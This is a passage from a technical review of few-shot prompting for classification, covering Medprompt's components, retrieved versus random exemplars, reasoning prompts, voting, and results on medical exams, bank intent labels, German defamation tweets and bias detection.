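Medprompt follows the six-step procedure described earlier, with five retrieved exemplars and a vote over five runs, and adds two steps. GPT-4 answers each training question as it writes the rationale, and Medprompt excludes questions that GPT-4 gets wrong from the retrieval pool. Medprompt also shuffles the new question's answer options before each run.

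Medprompt shuffles the answer options because GPT-4 slightly favours some positions in the list, regardless of which option is there. If the order never changed, all five runs would share that bias and the vote could not remove it.

The paper is inconsistent about how GPT-4 writes the rationales. Some passages say GPT-4 explains an answer it is given, as in CARP. In the published algorithm and prompt template, however, it has to find the answer itself, and the filter makes sense only if it does.

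### What each part added on MedQA

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 81.4% with ordinary five-shot prompting to 90.2% with Medprompt, which cut the errors almost in half. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine, had reached 86.5%.

Part of that rise probably comes from a newer model. The 81.4% dates from an earlier study of the first GPT-4 release, while Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, according to the follow-up by Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), *From Medprompt to o1*. A fairer baseline is the 83.9% reached with random exemplars when the team added Medprompt's parts one at a time. Measured from there, the gain is 6.3 points instead of 8.8. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, the post that announced the method, charts the accuracy after each addition.

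| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 81.7 | |
| Random exemplars | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| Random exemplars with rationales, and reasoning | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| Nearest exemplars with rationales, and reasoning | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| The same, with five shuffled runs and a vote | 90.2 | +1.8 |

In the paper's text, Nori and colleagues attribute 2.2 points of improvement to the vote, not 1.8. The 2.2 equals the difference between 88.4% and the 90.6% they reached with 20 exemplars and 11 runs, so it may come from that setup and include the effect of the extra exemplars.

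Choosing the nearest exemplars instead of random ones raised accuracy by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. Each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points on a test of this size, so the benefit of retrieval is small and uncertain here.

It might have looked larger in a different order. The team switched to nearest exemplars only after adding reasoning, and never tested them with direct answering. If R stands for that missing accuracy, the interaction between retrieval and reasoning is

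I = 88.4 − R − 87.3 + 83.9 = 85.0 − R

The two gains would add up if R were 85.0%, and they would overlap if it were higher. At 87.0%, for example, retrieval would have added 3.1 points if introduced first, and reasoning would then have added only 1.4, for the same final accuracy. The paper suggests that exemplars and reasoning can reinforce each other, but this sequence of tests can't show that.

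Nori and colleagues say the Shapley value would be a better way to divide the credit. It averages the gain from adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. Calculating it requires testing many more combinations, and they left that to future work.

There is better evidence that Medprompt's developers had not overfitted the prompt to the benchmarks. They set aside 20% of each dataset until the design was final, and average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions, compared with 90.6% on the rest. Medprompt also beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.3 points on eight further exam sets, including law, accounting and philosophy. Both results are for the full Medprompt method, not for retrieval or reasoning separately.

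The benchmark closest to classification is PubMedQA, which has 500 biomedical research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Accuracy rose from 75.2% with five-shot prompting to 82.0% with Medprompt. But PubMedQA resembles classification mostly in form, because "yes" answers a different question each time. The "yes" from a similar question is therefore weak evidence about the new case, whereas two messages about missing bank cards probably share a label.

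### How unchecked rationales spread an error

Medprompt relies on rationales written by GPT-4, which worked better than those written by clinicians. With five fixed exemplars and no voting, accuracy on MedQA was 83.8% with the expert rationales from the Med-PaLM 2 work and 86.9% with GPT-4's. Nori and colleagues suggest that a model's own explanations may better suit its strengths and limitations. GPT-4's rationales were also longer and more detailed, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from who wrote them or from their length and detail.

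Some of the rationales a model writes for itself are wrong, and retrieval can make this problem worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, found this while trying to build exemplars without labelled data. They had a version of GPT-3 write rationales and answers for arithmetic word problems and, without checking them, used eight of these worked problems as exemplars for each new problem. On MultiArith, a set of 600 such problems, accuracy was 86.2% with random exemplars and 82.8% with the most similar ones.

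One of their examples shows how this happens. GPT-3 had to work out how long a chef needs to cook the rest of 15 potatoes when 8 are already cooked and each takes 9 minutes. The nearest problems were about other chefs and potatoes, and in their rationales GPT-3 had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. With these exemplars it made the same mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random exemplars it correctly answered 63. One of those, about the price of restaurant meals, also contained an error, but the error was unrelated to the potato problem, so GPT-3 had nothing to copy.

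The overall error counts also show that similar exemplars did slightly better than random ones where GPT-3's own rationales were sound, and much worse where they were not. Without exemplars, GPT-3 failed on 128 of the 600 problems. It still failed on 46.9% of those (60 problems) with similar exemplars, but on 25.8% (33 problems) with random ones. Subtracting these from the overall errors leaves about 43 failures with similar exemplars and 50 with random ones among the 472 problems that GPT-3 had solved without exemplars.

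The errors were also concentrated among similar problems. Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight clusters by similarity, and GPT-3 failed on 52.3% of the problems in one cluster, compared with 21.3% overall. Retrieval for a problem in that cluster tends to return several examples with the same mistake.

On two other mathematics datasets with human-annotated rationales, similar exemplars beat random ones by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on AQuA. This fits the explanation that the rationales were at fault, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

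Auto-CoT uses the same exemplars for every new problem instead of choosing similar ones. It takes one problem from near the centre of each cluster, preferring short problems with short rationales. It scored 92.0% on MultiArith, about the same as the 91.7% for hand-written exemplars. However, *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) reports that ECHO, a later method that revises its rationales over several rounds, did better with exemplars from the new problem's own cluster. Similarity seems to be harmful mainly when the rationales are bad.

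### What the Medprompt filter catches and what it misses

Medprompt can still select examples by similarity because its training questions have known answers, which let it filter out those the model answered wrongly. This filter would have excluded the chef problems with wrong answers. However, in a cluster where the model fails half the time, it removes half the possible neighbours.

The paper's own example rationale passes the filter because its answer is correct, even though its reasoning is wrong. The question describes a runner with an exhalation dysfunction of the fourth and fifth ribs and asks which muscle could help correct it. The correct answer is pectoralis minor, a chest muscle attached to the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 chose it, reasoning that the muscle can pull the ribs down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed. In standard anatomy, the muscle lifts the ribs,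 which is why it can help free ribs stuck in the exhaled position.

How many bad rationales get through depends on how easily bad reasoning lands on the right answer. Let s be the share of rationales that are sound, and suppose these always reach the right answer. Let g be the probability that an unsound one reaches it too. Among the rationales that pass, the unsound share is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

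If 80% of the rationales are sound and the rest are blind guesses among four options (g = 0.25), the filter reduces the unsound share from 20% to 5.9%. With two labels, as in sorting film reviews (g = 0.5), the share falls only to 11.1%. These figures are rough because real mistakes are not blind guesses, but the filter should generally be weaker on tasks with few labels. It would have had nothing to remove in CARP, where GPT-3 received the correct label before writing the rationale.

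### The test on o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained for reasoning. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues then tested whether Medprompt's parts were still useful. They report that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with zero-shot prompting, 5.8 points higher than GPT-4 with the full Medprompt procedure.

The 96.0% apparently comes from a vote over 15 runs. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a post about the same experiments, reports 94.9% for a single run with the basic zero-shot prompt and a gain of 1.1 points from voting. The published accuracies on MedQA, MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams) and the Japanese licensing exam are all within 0.1 point of the results from a 15-run vote with a more detailed task description. "Zero-shot" is still accurate because the prompts had no exemplars. A single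 run also scores well above Medprompt, so the main conclusion stands.

The post also gives the change from the single-run baseline for each technique, in percentage points.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU (medical) | Japanese exam | US sample exam | US self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Five random exemplars | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
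| Five nearest exemplars | −2.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Vote over 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |

Voting helped on every benchmark, but exemplars mostly did not, and on MedQA the nearest ones lowered accuracy more than random ones did. The conclusion in the paper's abstract that few-shot prompting hinders o1-preview is a little strong, because the nearest exemplars lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points across the six benchmarks. They raised it by 1.2 points on MedMCQA, which has 4,183 questions, many more than MedQA. They also did better than random exemplars on four of the six benchmarks.

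The published template for five-shot prompts has a question, its options and the answer, but no place for a rationale. If all the few-shot tests used this template, the team never gave o1-preview the retrieved rationales that are central to Medprompt. OpenAI hid the model's internal reasoning, so the team could not have collected that reasoning to use as rationales.

There was also little room for improvement. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues point out that some MedQA questions have wrong labels or missing information, and that o1-preview may have reached the highest accuracy the dataset allows.

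### Exemplars and newer reasoning-trained models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *From Harm to Help* by testing exemplars with full reasoning. For each new question, they retrieved the most similar exemplars from a collection of 114,000, each with a detailed reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning-trained model. They gave these exemplars to five smaller reasoning-trained models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell by 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and by 4 to 8 points with three. It fell further on competition mathematics.

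Faulty rationales were blamed in the GPT-3 experiments, but these rationales were high quality. Wang and colleagues found that the models often treated a similar question as identical and copied steps that did not apply. A filter like Medprompt's can't prevent this, because it removes wrong rationales but keeps correct ones even when they are irrelevant.

Removing the exemplar before the model gave its final answer helped. In the simplest version, the model wrote its reasoning with the exemplar in view and then answered without it. This beat ordinary one-shot prompting but not prompting with no exemplars (zero-shot). In a more elaborate version, the model first listed how the exemplar's question differed from the new one, extracted a general strategy from the exemplar, and then solved the new question using only that strategy. Variants of this beat zero-shot prompting, by 4.8 points on GPQA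 for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.7 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Telling a reasoning-trained model to reason may still help, despite OpenAI's advice against it. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected 862 medical questions that fewer than half of their test models had answered correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 27.8% on these with no special prompting and 32.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. Medprompt's results varied by dataset.

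That five-point gain may be partly an artefact of how the questions were selected. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection depends on the models they tested, and o3-mini appears to have been one of them. A set chosen partly for a model's mistakes includes some questions it missed by chance, so almost any second attempt should score higher.

Medprompt's parts do not carry over reliably to small models either. *small model syndrome*, an undated report, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MedQA. A prompt with an instruction to reason and no examples scored 64.03%, higher than every version with examples, retrieved or not.

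As of December 2026, there is a fair case for leaving out exemplars when a reasoning-trained model answers exam questions, and a stronger case for voting if the extra computation is acceptable. But the models in these tests are well behind the current ones, and exam answers do not depend on local convention the way a hospital's or a bank's own labels do.

### Clinical tasks with fixed labels

Retrieval looks much more useful on a task with labels of that kind. In a 2025 experiment, seven small open models sorted passages of clinical notes into sections, such as a patient's history or medications, under two labelling schemes. Using the most similar labelled passages as exemplars gave the best macro-F1 for every model on every task and dataset. Macro-F1 scores each class on how many of its texts the model finds and how often the label is right when the model uses it, then averages the scores,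 counting rare classes as much as common ones. On the main task, retrieval raised macro-F1 by an average of 39.3% over zero-shot prompting and 21.1% over a fixed set of exemplars.

The comparison tested different ways of supplying exemplars, so it isolates the effect of retrieval but doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped. The gain is far larger than the 1.1 points that nearest exemplars added to Medprompt. One likely reason is that clinical notes are repetitive, and a passage that looks like a medication list is probably a medication list.

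Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, tested both retrieval and reasoning on a harder task. The model has to identify which of seven brain regions an epileptic seizure began in, based on a description of what happens to the patient during the seizure. They tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,268 descriptions from published surgical cases. Retrieval used TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Ge, Das and Guo (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*, had already found this simple method to be the best retriever for a related task, picking out medical terms in text.

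Averaged over the seven models, the main results come to the following. Weighted F1 counts each region in proportion to its frequency.

| Prompt | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answering | 41.7 | 16.1 |
| Three hand-written exemplars, direct answering | 42.5 | 16.8 |
| No exemplars, reasoning | 48.1 | 19.6 |
| Three hand-written exemplars, reasoning | 43.4 | 19.3 |
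| Three retrieved exemplars, direct answering | 48.4 | 18.5 |
| Three retrieved exemplars, five shuffled runs combined | 49.7 | 19.4 |

Retrieval and reasoning each raised weighted F1 by more than six points, but no prompt combined them, so the study doesn't show whether their gains overlap. It did test all four combinations of hand-written exemplars and reasoning. The interaction in weighted F1 was −5.4 points, because adding those exemplars to the reasoning prompt lowered the score. Retrieved exemplars might not have had the same effect.

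The study also cannot isolate the effect of how the exemplars were chosen. The retrieved exemplars were real cases, while the fixed ones were written for the prompt, so they differed in more than similarity. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a comparison with random real cases.

They also borrowed Medprompt's shuffling, changing the order of the seven regions between runs. Without exemplars, shuffling lowered average weighted F1 to 44.3, from 45.0 for five runs in a fixed order. Phi-4 accounts for the whole decline, and the other six models gained about a point on average.

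None of this helped much with rare regions, as the low macro-F1 scores show. Two regions account for almost 87% of the cases, so a model can get a respectable weighted F1 by classifying mostly those cases correctly.

A simple program that took the consensus label of the nearest cases, without using a language model, reached a weighted F1 of 55.7. No language model beat that score with any prompt. But 471 descriptions in the data had exactly the same wording as at least one other, so the nearest case was sometimes the same text. When Yuan and colleagues kept identical descriptions together, so that none could serve as a neighbour for its copy, the program's score dropped to 50.4. They did not repeat the language-model tests under this stricter rule, so the gains from retrieved exemplars are probably inflated as well.

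## How much the choice of examples matters: bank queries and German defamation posts

Retrieval helped far more with clinical notes than with medical exams. Its benefit varies just as much between two other tasks, and this time both have fixed labels. With retrieved examples, a frozen model can match fine-tuned classifiers on messages to a bank, but on German posts that may be criminally defamatory, retrieved examples work barely better than random ones.

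### Bank messages with 77 labels

BANKING77 is a collection of about 13,000 short customer messages, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. Some labels are hard to tell apart, such as those for a declined card and a problem with a card payment.

Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used retrieval both to pick exemplars and to narrow the choice of labels. Their prompt showed the model only the retrieved messages, usually 20, with their labels, and did not list all 77 labels. If the model wrote something that was not a label, the retriever's encoder replaced it with the closest label name. The retrieval pool was small, with five or ten messages per label, and neither the encoder nor the language model was trained on the task. These are some of their accuracies on BANKING77, in percent.

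| Method | 5 messages per label | 10 messages per label |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest message's label | 78.41 | 85.39 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 81.47 | 88.41 |
| OPT 13B, 20 exemplars | 81.23 | 85.65 |
| LLaMA 65B, 20 exemplars | 87.73 | 90.71 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, 20 exemplars | 87.56 | 90.58 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, as many exemplars as fit | 88.96 | 92.11 |

The larger LLaMA models beat the fine-tuned classifier, most clearly when labelled data was scarcest. But a short list of plausible labels might be enough to explain this, even if the models learned nothing from the retrieved messages.

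To check, Milios and colleagues kept the retrieved labels but replaced the messages with less similar ones that had the same labels. On HWU64, a comparable collection with 64 labels, accuracy fell for both models they tried, so similar messages helped beyond narrowing the list of possible labels. The same swap made almost no difference on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with more than 25 emotions.

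Hiding the other labels is risky because the right one may not be among those retrieved. GoEmotions has a "neutral" label for comments that express no emotion. Of the 1,605 test comments with this label, only 9% had it among their three most common retrieved labels. Neutral comments can be about anything, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble each other.

### The 2025 test of retrieval, order and reasoning

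Khrapunova (2025), in *Bridging Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Performance in Text Classification through Retrieval-Augmented Prompting*, tested newer models on BANKING77 and AG News, the four-topic news dataset also used for CARP. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3. Here every prompt listed all the labels, so retrieval could suggest plausible labels but not shorten the list.

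The retriever was a cross-encoder, a model that processes two texts together and scores how well they match. This is usually more accurate than comparing embeddings but much slower, because the model must process every test message separately with each of the 10,003 messages in the pool. The prompt included the ten best matches, with at most five per label.

On BANKING77, the best fine-tuned encoder scored 93.86%, and the three models were 19 to 26 points behind it without exemplars. Retrieved exemplars closed almost the whole gap, and GPT-4o slightly overtook the encoder, which implies a gain of at least about 19 points. On AG News, the best prompts raised accuracy from 84–85% to 88–90%, but the models were still 4 to 6 points behind. Khrapunova found that the retrieved exemplars were closer to the new text on BANKING77 than on AG News, which may explain part of the difference.

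Placing the most similar example last instead of first raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in almost every combination of model and dataset, though Llama's accuracy barely changed.

Adding reasoning lowered accuracy in every case, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, with larger losses on BANKING77. Each example now included a rationale of up to 30 words, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from the text and its correct label. On AG News, reasoning changed 4.6% of GPT-4o's labels. Labels went from right to wrong for 2.7% of the texts and from wrong to right for 1.6%.

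One of the lost answers was for a story about the software company Novell reorganising to focus on Linux. The correct label was "sci/tech", but GPT-4o chose "business" because the story was mainly about corporate strategy. That argument is sensible but does not match how the dataset's creators separated the two categories. Khrapunova concludes that these tasks depend more on the annotators' conventions than on deep reasoning.

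The prompt may also have contributed, because it required the model to give its reasoning first but also to output only the label "without any other characters". Khrapunova acknowledges that rationales written or checked by people might have worked better.

The work would also be worth repeating because Khrapunova is an independent researcher and published it in a minor engineering journal. Khrapunova did not test random exemplars, so it is unclear how much of the 19 points came from choosing them well. Reasoning without exemplars was not tested either, so the four-way comparison is not possible. Khrapunova recommends the method to organisations with few labelled texts, but the retrieval pool for BANKING77 was the full training set, the same data that trained the encoders. The results from Milios and colleagues, who used at most 770 messages, are better evidence for that recommendation.

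Smaller models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Park, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification*, tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on BANKING77 and five other collections of customer requests. Each model received 20 retrieved examples, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction lowered accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in five and left one unchanged, for an average loss of half a point. On BANKING77, the three models' accuracy changed by −0.40, +1.37 and −0.68 points.

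Rewriting the labels worked better. For each new message, Park and colleagues had the model look at the retrieved examples and make their label names more distinct, for example by changing "verify_pan" to "verify_pan_card_details". This raised accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 1.6 to 4.0 points on BANKING77. Clearer names can help more than longer reasoning when labels are hard to tell apart.

### German posts and the law on defamation

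GermEval is a series of competitions in German language processing. One 2026 task was to decide whether a tweet falls under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, which cover insult, defamation and knowingly false defamation. The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant.

The labels follow a scheme of six yes-or-no questions that legal and language researchers had developed in 2019:

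1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it mainly a value judgement and not a factual claim?
4. Is it an abusive insult, meant only to defame?
5. Does it contribute to a topic of public interest?
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism in order to offend?

A post is not criminally relevant if the answer to any of the first three questions is "no". If all three answers are "yes", a "yes" to the fourth makes the post relevant. If the fourth answer is "no", the post is relevant only if it is not of public interest and is abusive criticism. The third question excludes factual claims because a court would need evidence from outside the post to judge whether they are true.

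Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, gave four open models different amounts of this legal information:

- **Title:** only the numbers and titles of the sections.
- **Description:** a short summary of what makes a post criminally relevant.
- **Implicit:** all six questions in one prompt, with a single answer at the end.
- **Explicit:** a separate prompt for each question, after which a program works out the label from the answers.

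They combined each level with zero-shot prompting and with six ways of choosing eight exemplars. Dense similarity compares embeddings. BM25 scores texts by the words they share, and fusion alternates between the results of these two. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) selects exemplars that are similar to the new post but different from each other. The diversity method groups the pool into clusters and draws one exemplar from each. The last method draws exemplars at random.

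Gnadt and colleagues kept the models from reasoning freely by turning off their thinking modes and allowing at most ten tokens per answer, enough for "True" or "False". They used three-quarters of the tweets as the retrieval pool and tested the models on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every tweet.

### Retrieved, random and fixed exemplars

Macro-F1, averaged over the four models and four levels of legal information, rose from 0.495 with zero-shot prompting to 0.574 with exemplars. How the exemplars were chosen mattered much less, as these averages over the four levels show.

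| Exemplars chosen by | Gemma-4 26B | Gemma-4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | EuroLLM 22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense similarity | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.579 | 0.438 |
| MMR | 0.709 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.401 |
| Diversity | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.384 |
| Fusion | 0.705 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.427 |
| BM25 | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.430 |
| Random draw | 0.696 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.388 |

Selecting examples by dense similarity beats random selection by an average of 0.013, and most of that gain comes from EuroLLM, the weakest model. For Qwen3.5, it does worse than random selection. Random examples alone gave about 85% of the improvement over zero-shot prompting.

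Gemma-4 26B achieved the highest score, 0.733, with the Implicit prompt and examples chosen by dense similarity. It scored 0.717 with the same prompt and random examples. A simple program that gave each post the label of its nearest neighbour, judged by shared words, scored 0.644, and only Gemma-4 26B consistently beat it.

At their best settings by macro-F1, the models still missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts, while the nearest-neighbour program missed 64%. Of the posts flagged by the best setting overall, 44.5% were criminally relevant. Among 1,000 posts, about 130 of them criminally relevant, that setting would find about 96, miss 34 and wrongly flag 120. Gnadt and colleagues therefore see these models as a way to select posts for human review, not as automatic moderators.

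A fixed set of exemplars did better than any form of retrieval. For Gemma-4 26B, Gnadt and colleagues drew 30 random sets of eight exemplars, tested each on 300 labelled posts and kept the best. With the Implicit prompt, that set scored 0.754, which is 0.021 above the best retrieval method and 0.037 above random exemplars. The choice of exemplars therefore mattered on this task, but similarity to the new post was a poor way to choose them.

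The winning set gives some idea of what helped. One of its non-criminal examples is "Krankes Pack!" ("Sick rabble!"), an insult with no identifiable target. Another is a violent fantasy about people on a motorway, which is repellent but not defamatory. Examples like these can show where the legal boundary lies regardless of which post is being classified.

The fixed set's lead is less certain than it looks. Only about 39 of the 300 posts used to choose the set were criminally relevant, and Gnadt and colleagues do not say whether they left those posts out of the final scoring. They also did not enter this method in the competition, so it has no result on the organisers' separate test set.

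The design also removed one of retrieval's main advantages. On BANKING77, a message about a late card retrieves mostly messages about late cards, and their labels alone are a strong hint. Every prompt in the main GermEval experiments, however, had four criminally relevant exemplars and four others, whatever the new post was like. This balance hid some information in the neighbours' labels from the model, since the nearest neighbour of a criminally relevant post was also criminally relevant 36% of the time, compared with 13% of posts overall.

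### Legal steps as prescribed reasoning

The Explicit setting resembles chain-of-thought prompting because it divides the decision into steps. But Gnadt and colleagues fixed the steps in advance, and the model answered each with one word. In free chain-of-thought prompting, the model chooses which considerations to raise, and its label may not follow from them. In the Explicit setting, a program computes the label from the model's answers, so the label always follows from them, but nothing shows why the model gave each answer.

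The full results allow a comparison like the four-way one, with the legal steps replacing free reasoning. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Exemplars | Titles only | Six separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.549 |
| Random | 0.544 | 0.583 |
| Nearest (dense similarity) | 0.548 | 0.614 |

The benefits of the steps and the exemplars overlap, presumably because both help the model understand what the law covers. Random exemplars raise the score by 0.086 when the prompt has only titles but by 0.034 when it has separate questions, an interaction of −0.052.

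Choosing similar exemplars, on the other hand, helps more with the separate questions (0.031) than with the titles alone (0.004). It may be easier to find a useful exemplar for a narrow question, such as whether a post has an identifiable target, than for the whole legal judgement. However, almost all of this difference comes from Qwen3.5. Similar exemplars lowered its score by about 0.05 with titles only and raised it by 0.07 with the separate questions.

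The comparison has two flaws. First, the exemplars for the separate questions came from a smaller pool of 797 tweets, for which one of the researchers had answered each question by hand. Second, without exemplars, Gemma-4 26B responded to about a fifth of the posts with a request for more information about the target, and Gnadt and colleagues left those posts out of the score. With exemplars, the model nearly always gave an answer.

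Gemma-4 26B did better with all six questions in one prompt than with the steps, while the smaller Gemma-4 E4B did much worse with the single prompt. In an earlier experiment on the German law against incitement to hatred, more abstract legal information worked better, so the right amount of detail seems to vary with the law and the model.

Even a strong model can do badly without a definition of the labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 with only the section titles and no exemplars. It found every criminally relevant post but flagged about two-thirds of all posts. With the separate questions and similar exemplars, it scored 0.716, slightly above Gemma-4 26B in the same setting (0.698). Both the instructions and the exemplars had changed, so it is unclear which helped.

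Fine-tuning was also competitive. After training on the labelled tweets, Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.741 without exemplars, while its best score with the same instructions but without fine-tuning was 0.582. On the competition's test set, the fine-tuned model scored 0.74 and the best prompted model scored 0.72. The fine-tuned model was right about 70% of the posts it flagged but missed 57% of the criminally relevant ones, so it is less suitable for selecting posts for review.

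### Number, order and class balance

By 2022, researchers knew that few-shot prompts were sensitive to details that should not matter. In 2021, Tony Zhao and co-authors found that models were more likely to predict labels that were frequent among the exemplars or appeared near the end of the prompt. In 2022, Yao Lu and co-authors showed that reordering the same exemplars could move a model's accuracy from near the best known to near chance.

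Later results confirm that example order matters, though the size of the effect varies widely. On BANKING77, Milios and colleagues raised OPT 13B's accuracy from 73.64% to 85.65% by putting the most similar example last instead of first, while the same change raised LLaMA 65B's accuracy by 2.63 points. They conclude that larger models are less sensitive to order, but OPT was also trained on far less text than LLaMA. Within the LLaMA family, the 65-billion-parameter model was less sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter model on BANKING77 but more sensitive on HWU64.

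The GermEval experiments tested both of the biases Zhao described. Gnadt and colleagues compared balanced exemplars with a mix that matched the class proportions in the data, where about one exemplar in eight was criminally relevant. They also put the criminally relevant exemplars first, last or in random positions. The table shows macro-F1 with the Implicit prompt and dense similarity. The first two columns average over the orders, and the last two over the class mixes.

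| Model | Balanced | Matching the data | Criminal posts first | Criminal posts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.723 | 0.732 | 0.740 | 0.717 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.571 | 0.677 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.630 | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.617 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.451 | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.507 |

Matching the data raised macro-F1 by an average of 0.083, about six times the average benefit of choosing similar exemplars. The scores rose because the models flagged fewer posts. Precision improved for all four models, but they also missed a larger share of the criminally relevant posts. For Qwen3.5, that share rose from 32% to 68%. Zhao described this bias towards frequent labels. Whether it helps depends on whether missed posts or wrongly flagged ones matter more.

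All four models except Gemma-4 E4B showed the bias towards recent labels, finding more of the criminally relevant posts when criminally relevant exemplars came last. The effect of exemplar order could be large. With balanced exemplars, moving the criminally relevant ones from random positions to the front raised Qwen3.5's score from 0.597 to 0.704.

Such gains are easy to overestimate, because the arrangement that scores best on one set of posts may do so partly by chance. For Gemma-4 26B, exemplars that matched the data, with the criminal posts first, did better than the default in cross-validation, but on the competition's test set they scored 0.70 and the default scored 0.72.

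The number of exemplars also mattered more than how they were chosen. In a preliminary test with two kinds of prompt, average macro-F1 rose from 0.532 with four exemplars to 0.561 with eight, 0.585 with 16 and 0.613 with 32. Gnadt and colleagues still used eight in the main experiments to limit the cost.

Gemma-4 26B stopped improving after eight exemplars, while the other three models continued to gain. Milios and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023, with large models making better use of long prompts and small ones mostly levelling off or declining. The effect of size may have changed as small models improved, or it may depend on the task.

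### What happens when the labels are wrong

In 2022 Sewon Min and co-authors reported that giving exemplars random labels lowered accuracy surprisingly little on many tasks. This suggested that the model mainly learns the format, the kind of text and the possible labels from exemplars, and hardly learns which text goes with which label. If so, there would be little reason to choose exemplars carefully for their labels.

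Milios and colleagues repeated the test with retrieved exemplars, shuffling the labels within each prompt. On HWU64, this reduced accuracy more than swapping in less similar messages or replacing the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. The drop grew with the number of shuffled exemplars and was bigger for the larger model. Accuracy stayed well above chance, so the models were still using the meaning of the label names.

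The two findings are compatible if models combine the exemplars with their own understanding of the labels. When the label names are enough, as with positive and negative reviews, wrong exemplars do little harm. When the labels are 64 overlapping customer requests, the exemplars contain more of the necessary information. GPT-3 also followed the exemplars about two-thirds of the time in the CARP test with swapped label words.

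Mislabelled texts in the retrieval pool are therefore a more serious problem for many-label tasks, and perhaps for stronger models. If the nearest exemplar is mislabelled, placing it last would give the wrong label extra weight, a risk Khrapunova also points out.

### Harmful content where retrieval did help

The GermEval result doesn't mean that retrieval fails on harmful content in general. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 English datasets of stereotypes, hate speech and similar material. The model had to identify which of nine characteristics, such as gender, race or religion, each text attacked, if any. The prompt prohibited explanations, so these results concern retrieval without chain-of-thought prompting.

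With five exemplars, retrieval beat random choice for all five models. Macro-F1 over the nine characteristics, in percent, was as follows.

| Model | Random exemplars | Retrieved exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.39 | 46.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.74 | 44.58 |
| GLM-4 9B | 51.23 | 73.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.86 | 73.16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.85 | 60.44 |

The gains were smaller, at 3 to 8 points of F1, when the models only had to decide whether a text was biased. Retrieval mainly reduced the number of biased texts they missed. It did little to reduce false alarms, and even with retrieved exemplars, four of the five models flagged more than half of the unbiased texts. Fine-tuned classifiers did better still, with RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters) reaching a macro-F1 of 81.30%.

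The gains may be large partly because the labels follow rules a model could not predict. Majumdar and colleagues count bias against Arabs as racial, although one of their source datasets counted it as religious, and they count bias against Jewish people as both. A similar exemplar shows the model the rule.

The datasets may also have made retrieval easier. Several contain many sentences built from the same templates, and in some every biased text concerns the same characteristic. A neighbour from the same dataset then reveals much of the answer. Majumdar and colleagues removed test texts nearly identical to training texts, but sentences from a shared template can differ enough to remain.

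Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, found a smaller benefit on Arabic memes, which a model must classify as hateful or not from both the image and its text. They ranked the labelled memes once by similarity of text and once by similarity of image. Each meme d then received the score

s(d) = 1 / (60 + text rank) + 1 / (60 + image rank)

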